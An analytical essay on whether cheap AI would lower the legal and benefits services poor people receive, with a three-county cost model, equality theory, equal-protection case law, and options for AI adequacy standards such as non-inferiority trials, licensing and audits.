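Evaluation finds common errors more easily than rare ones. Michigan could have had a caseworker check 20 of MiDAS's fraud findings before sending them out. At an error rate of 85 percent, about 17 would have been wrong, and at $60 each the check would have cost $1,200. But if a system misreads a rare type of pension and is therefore wrong about one family in 1,000, a random sample of 200 cases would miss the error about 82 percent of the time. Those families would still need a letter that lists the pension and the amount, and a hearing before someone who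 can correct the error.

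## Whether cheap AI would lower the service poor people get

Testing can show whether an AI system is good enough today, but it can't show what a government will pay for once it owns a cheap system that passes. Critics fear that poor people would gradually get AI and nothing else. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governments tend to pay only for what courts require.
2. Courts set the minimum low, and partly by what lawyers ordinarily do.
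3. AI can reach that minimum at a fraction of the cost.
4. People who depend on the state can't go elsewhere.
5. So AI becomes the normal service for the poor, while everyone else keeps human professionals.

### What governments pay for

After *Gideon*, California left public defence to its counties. California's Office of the State Public Defender (2025) reports that the state has historically played almost no role in funding or monitoring it. In Marketplace's *The nationwide public defense system is at a "breaking point"* (2026), Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, says that California counties spend 56 cents on defence for every dollar they spend on prosecution. Some gap is expected, because prosecutors also handle cases against defendants who hire their own lawyers. Boudin also says that in San Benito County, a private firm on a flat fee spent less than five minutes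 with each client, filed no motions and took no cases to trial, which is harder to excuse.

A court-appointed lawyer writing in For the Defense calculated that the $750 cap on fees in felony drug cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes to $15 an hour if a case takes 50 hours.

But governments often do more than courts require. Seventeen California counties had public defender offices before *Gideon*, and no court ordered Congress to create Medicaid. Boudin praises South Dakota and Ohio for providing some state-level funding. The claim is therefore too strong as a general rule about government, but more convincing for services whose users have little political influence, such as criminal defence. San Benito's clients seem to have received less than the law requires, which suggests that a legal minimum does little if nobody enforces it.

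### A minimum that can move

If judges look to common practice, they will find that some defendants get very little of a lawyer's time. Law360's *Public Defenders Are 'Dangerously' Overworked, Report Finds* cites St. Clair County, Missouri, where defenders reported 350 felony cases per lawyer in 2022. If that was a year's work, each felony got an average of less than six hours. The national workload study allows 35 hours for even the least serious felonies. Compared with six hours of a lawyer's time, an AI defender with a little help from a lawyer might not seem much worse.

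The Supreme Court doesn't always defer to common practice, as *Padilla* showed, and common practice can also improve. If AI lets most defenders search every police recording, a lawyer who searches none will stand out, and judges may start to treat the search as part of a competent defence. But if offices use the same software as a reason to stop paying investigators, visits to witnesses could become unusual, and the minimum for work with people could fall even as the minimum for work with documents rises.

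### Whether AI is really cheap

Leading models can research a legal question for about $3, but a defence involves much more than research. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) identify three obstacles to savings. Rules on who may practise law can keep people from using AI. Judges and lawyers still need time to read and decide. And opposing sides can both use AI to do more, so neither gains much.

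Their example of the last problem is discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Digital documents should have made discovery cheaper, but parties used the extra material to burden their opponents. The same could happen in criminal cases. If AI cuts the time a defender needs to check an hour of police video from 60 minutes to six, but police hand over ten times as much video, her review will take as long as before.

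Poor offices face other burdens. Clark notes that AI systems that keep client data secure usually require a large investment. The Daily Journal's *How California's strict AI rules threaten access to justice* argues that strict rules for checking AI's output would be especially hard on rural defenders and legal aid lawyers.

All this makes good legal help expensive. But a county that only wants its convictions to stand can spend less. It doesn't have to match every search the prosecutor runs, because a convicted client must still prove prejudice. This weakens the objection from cost.

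### Nowhere else to go

A customer who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks. Cozier points out that bad legal representation leads to plea deals and prison rather than to defendants switching providers.

In Talk Justice (2025), Kevin De Liban, who fought Arkansas's home-care algorithm, describes how it affected people on Medicaid. In January 2016 about 30 clients called his office because the state had cut their care, often from eight hours a day to four or five. The office had received perhaps two dozen such calls in the previous four or five years. Some people got bedsores or were left lying in their own waste. When clients asked the state's nurses why their care had been cut, the nurses blamed the computer. De Liban argues that the law, the market and politics all do too little to deter this kind of harm.

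But his own story shows they can do something. After three years of lawsuits and public campaigning, the state legislature abandoned the algorithm, although its replacement had problems too.

AI might make people less dependent on the service the state provides. A defendant who doubts the county's AI could show its advice to a commercial chatbot and ask what it missed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI the one resource that people without lawyers can afford. But someone in jail usually can't do this, and after *Heppner* a defendant who does may create evidence for the prosecutor.

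People with money would probably keep their lawyers. Bibas (2025), a federal judge, expects this in *Lawyers' Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, even though he wants courts to embrace cheap legal AI. He compares it to medicine, where wealthier patients still pay for traditional care and others benefit from urgent-care clinics and nurse practitioners. Simshaw's *Access to A.I. Justice* also describes the opposite danger, that only expensive law firms can use legal AI effectively. Poor defendants would then keep their human lawyers, who would fall further behind. A rich defendant may well end up with both a good lawyer and good AI.

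### The case for cheap AI

Many people have no human service for AI to replace. Legal aid groups funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) handle civil problems such as evictions. Glover (2025), in *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*, reports that these groups turn away at least half of the requests they receive, and more than 60 percent in Boston.

AI could also give some criminal defendants better service than they get now. It could spend an hour with each of the people in San Benito who got five minutes, and ask each whether police searched his car. It could do this at midnight, or for someone who lives too far away to visit an office. A state could give its poorest county the same software as its richest, which would reduce what Boudin calls "justice by zip code". The software would make the same mistakes in every county, but a flat-fee lawyer who never files a motion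 also fails all his clients in much the same way.

Supporters also expect AI to free people for work that only people can do. The Los Angeles County Public Defender's Office began working with Amazon Web Services in 2023 on a system that reads scanned documents. According to Clark, it picks out the charges and maximum sentences, creates records for witnesses, and lets staff check the results. The project's goal, according to NACDL (2026), is to cut manual data entry by up to 85 percent, but Clark gives no measured result. Even if the system meets that goal, lawyers might gain little time if clerks do most of the typing.

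The office's technology chief, Mohammed Al Rawi, called savings "an excellent side effect" of the technology but not its purpose, according to Route Fifty's *How one public defender's office is embracing tech* (2023). The office has plenty of work to fill any hours saved. The president of its lawyers' union says it is "hundreds of attorneys short", according to the ACLU of Southern California.

New Jersey's chief public defender, Jennifer Sellitti, says her office's search tool has already given lawyers more time with clients. Stammbach and Henderson report this in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (2026), but they helped build the tool, and Sellitti runs the office that uses it. Stammbach and Henderson want AI to support defenders, and they firmly reject automating public defence.

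Legal aid leaders are hopeful as well. In a May 2025 survey of 112 legal aid professionals, 74 percent of organisations already used AI, according to LSC's *Why is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster than Other Legal Professionals?*. Law360's *Most Legal Aid Groups Are Using AI Tools In Their Work* adds that 90 percent of respondents thought using AI to its full potential could help them serve more clients, and nearly 20 percent thought they could serve over 50 percent more. These gains are estimates, and Everlaw, the company behind the survey, sells legal software.

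Optimism about AI may still be justified for legal aid, because a group that turns away half of its callers will probably spend a saved hour on the next caller. But a county board can take savings from the public defence budget and spend them on roads. The Social Security Administration had fewer people available to answer its phones as automation took over more calls.

### Two different comparisons

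*A Bridge or Substitute for Justice* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026) opens with Gerald Abila in Kampala, whose organisation, BarefootLaw, tries to bring legal help to remote parts of Uganda. Its title captures much of the disagreement. The same software might be a bridge where it helps people until a lawyer is available or leads them to one, and a substitute where no lawyer ever comes.

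Supporters and critics often disagree because they compare AI with different levels of service. Suppose a woman charged with a minor misdemeanour gets two hours of a lawyer's time today, while a proper defence takes 13.8 hours on average, according to the workload study. The county offers her an AI that researches her case thoroughly, plus half an hour with a lawyer. A supporter who compares this with the two hours can be right that more work is done on her case, and a critic who compares it with the 13.8 hours can also be right that the county has stopped trying to provide them.

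The choice of comparison should depend on what the person is owed. Bibas writes about civil courts, where he says AI is probably already better than people representing themselves. That is the natural comparison for a tenant with no right to a lawyer. A defendant facing jail has a right to counsel, so the critics' comparison fits her case better.

But that comparison has a drawback too. If the county rejects the AI and never hires the lawyers, the woman still gets only her two hours. Public defenders have been waiting for proper funding since 1963. A critic who would make her wait longer needs some reason to think that refusing AI would bring the money sooner.

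### Three counties with the same AI

Suppose three counties each handle 10,000 criminal cases a year with 50 public defenders, who cost $200,000 each. Each lawyer works 2,000 hours, so a case gets ten hours on average. The lawyer spends four of those hours reading, watching recordings and drafting, and the other six with clients, with witnesses and in court.

Each of the three counties buys an AI that does the four hours of desk work as well as a lawyer for $100 a case, or $1 million a year. Each then needs only 30 lawyers to provide the same six hours a case, which leaves it $3 million. Ash County spends the money on lawyers, Birch County cuts taxes, and Cedar County offers AI help to people who have no right to a lawyer, such as tenants and people who face only a fine.

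| County | Defenders | Lawyer's hours per case | Other people helped by AI | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of them, before AI | 50 | 10, including 4 of desk work | 0 | $10 million |
| Ash | 45 | 9, with no desk work | 0 | $10 million |
| Birch | 30 | 6, with no desk work | 0 | $7 million |
| Cedar | 30 | 6, with no desk work | 30,000 | $10 million |

Ash has fewer lawyers than before, but its clients get 50% more time for the human part of their defence. Birch's clients are no worse off if the AI is as good as lawyers at desk work. Cedar helps the most people. Its defendants might object that the county took money from a service it owes them to pay for one it doesn't owe anyone, but 30,000 people who had no help now get some.

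So a cheaper service isn't necessarily a worse one, even in Birch. But the figures include no time for checking the AI's work. If checking takes an hour a case, Birch needs five more lawyers and saves only $2 million.

The danger in Birch would come later, if a recession hit and the county board noticed that judges had overturned almost no convictions since the change. The board could then cut the number of defenders to 15, which would leave three hours per case and save another $3 million. But so few convicted people ever bring a claim that the lack of overturned convictions is very weak evidence that the defence is good. A client in Birch would have the same burden of proof as a client in Ash.

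If the falling-standard argument is right, most counties will behave like Birch. The offices in Los Angeles and New Jersey talk more like Ash, but they are run by defenders, who have good reason to want the saved time spent on their clients. Whether most counties follow Birch depends at least as much on who controls the savings as on how good the AI is.

### Whether a gap matters if everyone has enough

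Suppose every defendant in Birch gets a defense safely above the minimum, while anyone who can pay hires a lawyer with excellent AI and 40 hours for the case. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt would say that the gap itself doesn't matter. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), he argued that it matters morally whether people have enough money, not whether they have the same amount.

In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If they divide it equally, each gets four and everyone dies. Similarly, a defender with 40 hours and ten clients who each need five would fail all ten by dividing her time equally, but could properly defend eight by dividing it unequally. The Constitution wouldn't let her abandon the other two, but the example shows that equal division can be a bad choice when there isn't enough for everyone.

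Frankfurt thought a person has enough money when it is reasonable for him to be content with no more, which is a higher standard than a bare minimum. It is hard to say that the constitutional minimum for lawyers meets it. Courts upheld Robert Wayne Holsey's death sentence, but nobody facing execution would reasonably be content with a lawyer who drank as his did. A county that quoted Frankfurt in defence of its AI would have to show that its service met his standard, not just the one in *Strickland*.

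An egalitarian can reply that how much legal help is enough depends on what other people have. A prisoner's antibiotic works just as well if a rich patient gets a better room, but a motion works less well if the prosecutor has better software and more time to answer it. Better legal help for rich defendants can also hurt poor ones. Suppose prosecutors have time for 100 trials a year. If private lawyers use AI to make their clients' cases far more work to prosecute, prosecutors may offer those clients generous deals and save their trial time for poor defendants who rely on the county's AI. The poor defendants would then get worse plea offers even though their own legal help hadn't changed.

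The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a different reply in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), arguing that equality is more about whether people can relate to one another as equals than about how much each person has. On that view, it would matter if a courtroom had separate lines for people with lawyers and people with AI on a screen, even if everyone got a fair sentence. People made a similar objection to AI avatars for rural patients.

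Frankfurt's view that everyone should have enough, not necessarily the same amount, seems right for many services. If two families both get a correct benefits decision and a clear letter, it hardly matters that one of them also hired an adviser. The view works less well for criminal defence, where a fixed minimum can become inadequate when the prosecution improves.

### Someone in the room

Suppose two men plead guilty to the same theft and get the same fair sentence. A lawyer explained the offer to one of them and stood beside him in court. The other got equally good advice from an AI on a tablet. Many people would feel that the second man missed out on something, though it is hard to say what.

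Part of the benefit of a human lawyer may be practical. A lawyer who visits a jail might notice a bruise that her client hasn't mentioned. That kind of benefit would show up in results if they were measured carefully enough. Clark hopes that AI will leave lawyers more time for judgment calls that "only a human advocate can make", which is also mostly a claim about results.

Another part is about respect. When the state tries to imprison someone, it sends a prosecutor, a judge and a bailiff. Giving him one person on his side acknowledges that what happens to him is worth somebody's time. One defender told Stammbach and Henderson that "clients have a right to counsel, not to machines".

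In *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (1988), Casper, Tyler and Fisher found that felony defendants' satisfaction depended on how fairly they thought the process had treated them, as well as on their sentence. But the study predates AI defenders, so it doesn't show whether fair treatment has to come from a human being. Some defendants might prefer a patient machine to a hurried lawyer.

Human presence probably has some value of its own, but five minutes with a stranger in a hallway doesn't provide much of it. If San Benito's clients had to choose between those five minutes and an hour with a good AI, the AI could easily be the better choice. The value of presence is a stronger argument for Ash's nine hours than for keeping the old system.

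### What equal protection offers

A poor defendant who objected to the gap might invoke the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The main obstacle would be the Supreme Court's decision in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Texas paid for its schools partly through local property taxes. In the 1967–68 school year, the poor and mostly Mexican American district of Edgewood taxed property at the highest rate in the San Antonio area and raised $26 per pupil. Alamo Heights, a richer district, raised $333 at a lower rate. With state and federal money included, Edgewood had $356 per pupil and Alamo Heights had $594.

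The Court upheld the system five to four. Justice Powell wrote that, at least where wealth is involved, the clause doesn't require "absolute equality or precisely equal advantages". The children of Edgewood had not been shut out of school altogether. He also found that education was not a fundamental right under the Constitution, so Texas needed only a rational reason for its system, and local control qualified as one.

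Unlike those children, a defendant could point to an express constitutional guarantee, the right to counsel, but it might not help him much. If the AI met the Sixth Amendment standard, a court would probably say that he had received what the Constitution guarantees, and if it didn't, he could win under the Sixth Amendment without needing equal protection. Powell noted in his opinion that *Douglas v. California* did not deal with "relative differences in the quality of counsel".

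*Rodriguez* would also make it hard to challenge differences between counties. If Ash provided nine hours with a lawyer and its neighbour provided almost none, the neighbour could defend the difference by citing local control, as Texas did.

A claim of racial discrimination would also be difficult, because the defendants would have to prove that the county intended to discriminate. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), an unequal effect alone has not been enough to violate the Equal Protection Clause. The ACLU of Southern California says that excessive defender workloads hurt low-income Black, brown and immigrant defendants most, and a bad AI service could affect the same people. But a county that bought the cheapest system for everyone would say that it only wanted to save money.

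State constitutions may offer more protection than the federal one. Families in the Edgewood school district challenged Texas's school funding system and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973. They won in 1989, when the Texas Supreme Court struck the system down under the state constitution, which requires an efficient system of public schools. A state court could likewise read its own constitution to require better or more equal defence than the federal one does.

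## Ways to write an adequacy standard for AI

A state that wants poor people to get more than the federal minimum has to decide what an AI service must do to count as adequate. It could hold a human professional responsible for the AI's work, license the AI itself, or require proof that it is no worse than a named alternative. It could also give people the right to insist on a human, or regulate the whole service through audits and staffing rules. These approaches catch different failures, so a state might need more than one.

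### A professional who answers for the work

Most American rules on lawyers' use of AI keep a human lawyer responsible. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers published a model policy with Clark's white paper in July 2026. The policy requires a qualified attorney to review all AI-generated content before anyone uses it, confirm every citation in a conventional legal database, and record those checks for each court filing. Offices may not let AI make strategic decisions, talk to clients without a lawyer's oversight, or replace "essential client contact". The imagined county's AI defender, which interviews clients and recommends pleas, would break most of these rules. But the policy is a template, and an office that adopts it enforces it through its own committee, which spot-checks filings and usage logs.

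Clark concedes that a lawyer working alone with an overwhelming caseload can't check every sentence as carefully as someone at a well-funded firm. The white paper recommends using AI where checking is feasible and, where there is time only for spot checks, considering whether the risk is acceptable. This advice is realistic but hard to reconcile with a policy that requires a lawyer to review everything.

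California has turned the same idea into law with a statute the governor signed on 30 September (reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026). A lawyer "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence", must take reasonable steps to verify its output, and must tell the court about its use in any document submitted. A responsible lawyer must personally verify every citation in a court filing. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the law firm Holland & Knight thinks AI may still help with research and drafting.

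The statute does not define "delegate", an omission that Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) criticised before the bill passed. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", wording that might permit handing over nearly all of it. Under the more useful test in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix J* (2026), someone who pastes AI text into a court filing "without substantive review" has in effect delegated a professional judgment. The imagined county's supervising lawyer has 42 minutes for each case and would often be delegating by that test.

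Lawmakers' reasons for the ban may no longer hold as AI improves. *SB 574* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, explains that AI's tendency to hallucinate makes it "unsuited to practice law unsupervised". Its main example is GPT-4, a model from 2023, but the ban applies to later systems however accurate they become.

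The State Bar of California has separately proposed changes to lawyers' ethical rules. The first draft, from March 2026, required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output used for a client, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). *How California's strict AI rules threaten access to justice for public defenders* (Stephens, 2026) argues that this would hurt public defenders most. Stephens runs a defender office inside a law school and also works for Steno, which sells services to lawyers.

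Stephens describes a lawyer with 400 active files who uses AI to draft a routine motion. She spends an hour checking unfamiliar text instead of an hour writing the motion from a template. A firm that charges $1,000 an hour can pass that cost on to its client, but she can't. An hour of checking for each file would take about a fifth of her working year. Stephens would match the amount of checking to the stakes, accept automated quality checks for low-risk work, and make exceptions for legal aid and public defence. Those exceptions would weigh the risk of an AI error against "the absolute certainty of zero representation".

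The State Bar had already softened its draft when Stephens wrote. Under the June version, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers should use professional judgment about AI's output generally and must verify the legal authorities they cite. Stephens is still right that a list of medical appointments needs less scrutiny than a brief. His exception for public defence is harder to accept, because the state may not leave a defendant facing jail without representation as the alternative.

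Checking a draft does little to reveal what the AI left out. A lawyer who checks only the finished motion, for example, won't learn that the AI skipped a police report. This risk grows with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. California's highest court had asked for rules that addressed agentic AI, but Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* points out that the term does not appear in the State Bar's draft.

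A lawyer can formally comply just by signing. Judges and state bars enforce these duties, usually after someone has spotted a mistake, and can be lenient. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a Los Angeles judge chose a penalty one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar.

### A licence for the software

If no lawyer checks the AI's work, a regulator could license the AI and suspend it for poor work, as Swisher proposes. But the AI may change after it is licensed, because its supplier updates the model or the county switches to a cheaper legal database. A useful licence would therefore cover a particular version, with particular settings and data sources, for particular kinds of case. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration already approves some changes to medical devices in advance, so that manufacturers can make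 them without a new review, and a regulator of legal AI could do the same.

Utah's plan for AI prescription renewals resembles a provisional licence, because doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. If they found no errors, Utah could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate for that class was below about 1.2 percent. That assurance might be enough for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner.

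A supplier could pass the examination without providing an adequate service, either by training its software on the examination or by submitting its best version and selling counties a weaker one. The regulator should therefore test the service that clients use by sending it invented clients without warning. It should not rely on complaints, because clients who never learn that the software missed a defence won't complain about it.

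A regulator could make the threat of suspension believable by licensing a county's AI system only if the county keeps a second licensed system or enough lawyers to take over urgent cases. Keeping that backup would reduce the savings.

### Proof that it is no worse

Before any county relies on an AI, a state could require its supplier to show that the AI performs no worse than a named comparator. Medical researchers test new drugs this way in non-inferiority trials. No trial can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so the researchers first decide how much worse a new treatment may be, a difference they call the margin.

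Suppose lawyers make a serious error in 5 percent of cases, and the state sets a margin of 2 percentage points. Reviewers examine one group of cases handled by lawyers and another handled by AI, without knowing which is which. The state wants two assurances:

1. If the AI's true error rate is 7 percent, the trial should pass it no more than 2.5 percent of the time.
2. If its true rate is 5 percent, the same as the lawyers', the trial should pass it 80 percent of the time.

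Statisticians call these a one-sided error rate of 2.5 percent and a power of 80 percent. The number of cases needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,860.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two assurances. The margin, 0.02, is squared, so halving it makes the trial about four times as large. The next table assumes that the lawyers' rate stays at 5 percent.

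| AI's true rate of serious errors | Margin | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | 1,860 |
| 5% | 1 point | 7,460 |
| 4% | 2 points | 750 |
| 3% | 2 points | 380 |

An AI that is clearly better than the lawyers needs a much smaller trial, so this approach favours suppliers with good products. The trial can still be expensive. If each case takes two hours to review, 3,720 cases need 7,440 hours, or nearly four defenders working for a year. If each defender costs $200,000 a year, the review costs about $740,000, a quarter of what Birch County saved in its first year. With the narrower margin, the trial would cost nearly $3 million and use up the whole saving. Counties could share the cost by running one trial for the whole state.

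### Why the margin and the comparator are moral choices

With a 2-point margin, a county with 10,000 cases a year might expose up to 200 more people to serious errors. The county can use statistics to work out how many cases it needs to rule out greater harm, but not to decide whether it may accept that much. That should depend partly on what clients get in return. In Ash County, they get three more hours of a lawyer's time outside desk work, which could make up for a slightly less reliable AI. In Birch, the savings would go to taxpayers, so it is hard to see why clients, who would bear the risk, should accept any margin. A state could also allow no margin and require proof that the AI makes fewer serious errors than the lawyers.

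The comparator matters even more. Suppose an AI makes serious errors in 8 percent of cases, overloaded lawyers in 12 percent, and lawyers with enough time in 5 percent. With a 2-point margin, the AI easily passes against the overloaded lawyers but fails against the lawyers with enough time. The county can't interpret the result until it decides what it owes the client. That suggests comparing the AI with a lawyer who has enough time when the defendant faces jail, and with no legal help when the defendant faces only a fine.

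A state that can't yet pay for enough defence lawyers might allow an AI that only outperforms the state's overloaded lawyers, since clients would still be better off. The state should set a date when that permission ends. Otherwise, its failure to fund defence would permanently lower the standard.

### How a bad system could pass

A county could make an AI look better by raising the caseloads of the lawyers it is compared with before the trial, or by hiring careless reviewers. If the reviewers miss half of all errors, true error rates of 5 percent for the lawyers and 8 percent for the AI appear to be 2.5 and 4 percent. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, so an AI that should fail appears to be within the margin. The reviewers therefore need enough time, and the state should plant known errors to see how many they find.

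A good average can also hide shared errors. An AI that failed every client in a group making up 3 percent of cases, and nobody else, would have an overall error rate of 3 percent and would probably pass. The state should set separate limits for groups it has reason to worry about. A few dozen cases from each group, rather than 1,860, would be enough to reveal a total failure like this one.

Assigning half of the defendants who face jail to an unproven AI might also violate their right to counsel. Philadelphia's murder defendants did not face that risk, because both groups got a lawyer. It would be safer to let lawyers conduct the real defence while the AI works separately on the same files. That would test the AI's research and reading of evidence, but not whether a frightened client would confide in it.

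### When the model changes

A trial shows how one version of the software performed. An update may correct one kind of mistake and introduce another, so the state has to repeat the trial when the model changes. A county with 10,000 cases a year would need about four and a half months to collect the 3,720 cases for a trial. With a 1-point margin it would need a year and a half, and by then the supplier might have retired the model.

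A quicker first step is to run old case files through each new version, which might take a day. If the answers get worse or change substantially, the county keeps the old version until the new one has passed a full trial. The state would have to keep those files secret and replace them regularly, because a supplier that knew them could tune its software to them.

The standard should compare each new version with the human comparator, not with the version it replaces. If each version could be up to 2 percentage points worse than its predecessor, three updates could raise the error rate from 5 percent to nearly 11 percent while still meeting the rule.

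### The right to insist on a human

Europe's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is the best-known model for a right to a human. Article 22 forbids organisations to rely on automation alone for decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. National data protection authorities enforce the rule, and people can go to court.

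A government could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it held that a German credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend. Final approval by the lender's employee is not enough on its own to take the score outside Article 22.

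California has adopted a narrower rule for workers, which *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes as the first of its kind in an American state. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it primarily, a human must "corroborate" the result. A manager could do that by clicking a button. Michigan's unemployment fraud findings showed that staff can take part in decisions without preventing many of the errors.

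Article 22 would suit a benefits agency, or a prison that uses AI to decide who sees a nurse, but it fits public defence poorly because an AI defender advises its client, who then decides himself whether to plead guilty. A right to human counsel would therefore have to cover services as well as decisions. Legislators would also have to leave out the exception for automated decisions authorised by law, since a state that wanted to save money could authorise its own system.

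Someone who can ask for a human may catch a mistake she recognises, such as a wage counted twice, but she is unlikely to ask about a defence she has never heard of. People who speak little English or distrust officials may not ask at all. A county would protect them better by giving everyone a lawyer unless they choose the AI than by making them ask for one.

The right also requires enough human lawyers. If a third of 10,000 clients asked for a lawyer and each case took ten hours, the county would need about 17 lawyers. If it kept only five, it would formally comply with the rule, but people would wait months. A strict deadline for providing a lawyer would in effect set a minimum level of staffing.

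### Rules for the whole service

A state can also regulate the service instead of the person signing each document. In the Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026), a subcommittee lists safeguards for AI that helps people without lawyers. Licensed attorneys would regularly review a sample of its output, with more checks for evictions and other serious matters. Outside experts would audit its accuracy before major updates. The operator would keep logs that nobody could alter, publish the AI's error rates, and contact people harmed by its mistakes. A named lawyer could stop the service. Users could ask for human review without explaining why.

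These are ideas for discussion, not adopted rules, but they address problems that case-by-case review misses. An auditor who finds a shared error can have the county contact every affected client. Ho and colleagues also argue that agencies must evaluate their AI. California has adopted standards for independent AI audits, which the governor's office calls the nation's first, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

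Published error rates can mislead. If lawyers review a random 400 of 10,000 cases and find serious errors in 5 percent, the true rate is probably between about 3 and 7 percent. A group that makes up 3 percent of clients would account for only about 12 of those 400 cases, too few to reveal anything but a very large problem. A county could also choose a friendly auditor or publish an average that hides the worst results, so a state public defence commission or another body that doesn't pay for the AI should choose the auditor.

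In criminal cases, the logs are dangerous because they record the client's answers, which a prosecutor would like to see. But an auditor still needs them to check what the AI asked. The state should leave the logs with the defence, protect them by statute, and publish only the totals.

The last safeguard is a rule that a county may not cut its staff or raise caseloads because it bought AI. This would be hard to enforce, since a county can give another reason for the cut. If ten of its 50 defenders leave and it doesn't replace them, it has cut its staff by a fifth without dismissing anyone, and it can blame the budget. Freezing the number of lawyers at 50 would be easier to enforce, but it would prevent Birch and Cedar from saving money even if their clients lost nothing, and it would keep lawyers overloaded in a county that already had too few.

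A better standard would set a minimum number of lawyer hours per case, not counting desk work. With a six-hour minimum, Birch could have reduced its defenders from 50 to 30, but not later to 15. An office could still inflate its time records, so auditors would need to compare them with jail visitor logs and court calendars. Clark's white paper supports the idea behind such a minimum, warning that a defender who relies on AI to carry an excessive caseload "without meaningful engagement" probably fails the duty of diligence.

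### What courts can order and what needs legislation

Courts applying *Strickland* can't set these standards in advance because they review one lawyer's work after a conviction. Judges have more power to set them when they regulate the legal profession, hear a suit against a whole system, or decide what process a benefits agency must provide.

| Approach | What courts could do now | What needs legislation |
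|---|---|---|
| Responsible professional | Adopt rules for lawyers and punish unchecked filings | Money for the time that checking takes |
| Licensed AI | In most states, the highest court could propose a licence for AI in its own courts | Changes to statutes on unlicensed practice; authority for AI to practise medicine |
| Test against a comparator | Require evidence of accuracy in a benefits case; order testing after finding a violation | Routine trials before any purchase |
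| Right to a human | Decide that "counsel" or a hearing officer must be human | A right for people to whom the Constitution promises no service |
| System safeguards | Approve a settlement or order a remedy in a suit over a whole service | Permanent staffing floors, public error rates and independent auditors |

The left-hand powers differ in how far existing law supports them. State courts already discipline lawyers, so they could require human review now. Requiring a comparator trial would be a bigger step. *Mathews* gives judges a reason to ask about error rates, and the judge in *K.W.* did examine how Idaho built its formula, but neither case requires a trial before an agency starts using software. In criminal defence, a court could extend the rule in *Mayer* from transcripts to lawyers, but no court has done so.

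Settlements can go further than judgments. New York agreed to lower caseloads in five counties to end the *Hurrell-Harring* suit, and a state sued over an AI defender could agree to audits and a minimum number of lawyer hours. In prison cases, the Supreme Court warned judges in *Lewis* against managing the details of how prisons run, and federal law requires their orders to go no further than necessary to correct the violation. A judge who found that AI triage was endangering prisoners could probably order the prison to measure its errors, but would have more trouble justifying a permanent staffing rule.

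Counties can start setting a standard without a court or a legislature. When they buy an AI system, they can require a fixed version, notice before updates, protected logs and access for outside auditors. They will have the most bargaining power while they still employ enough lawyers to do without the system.
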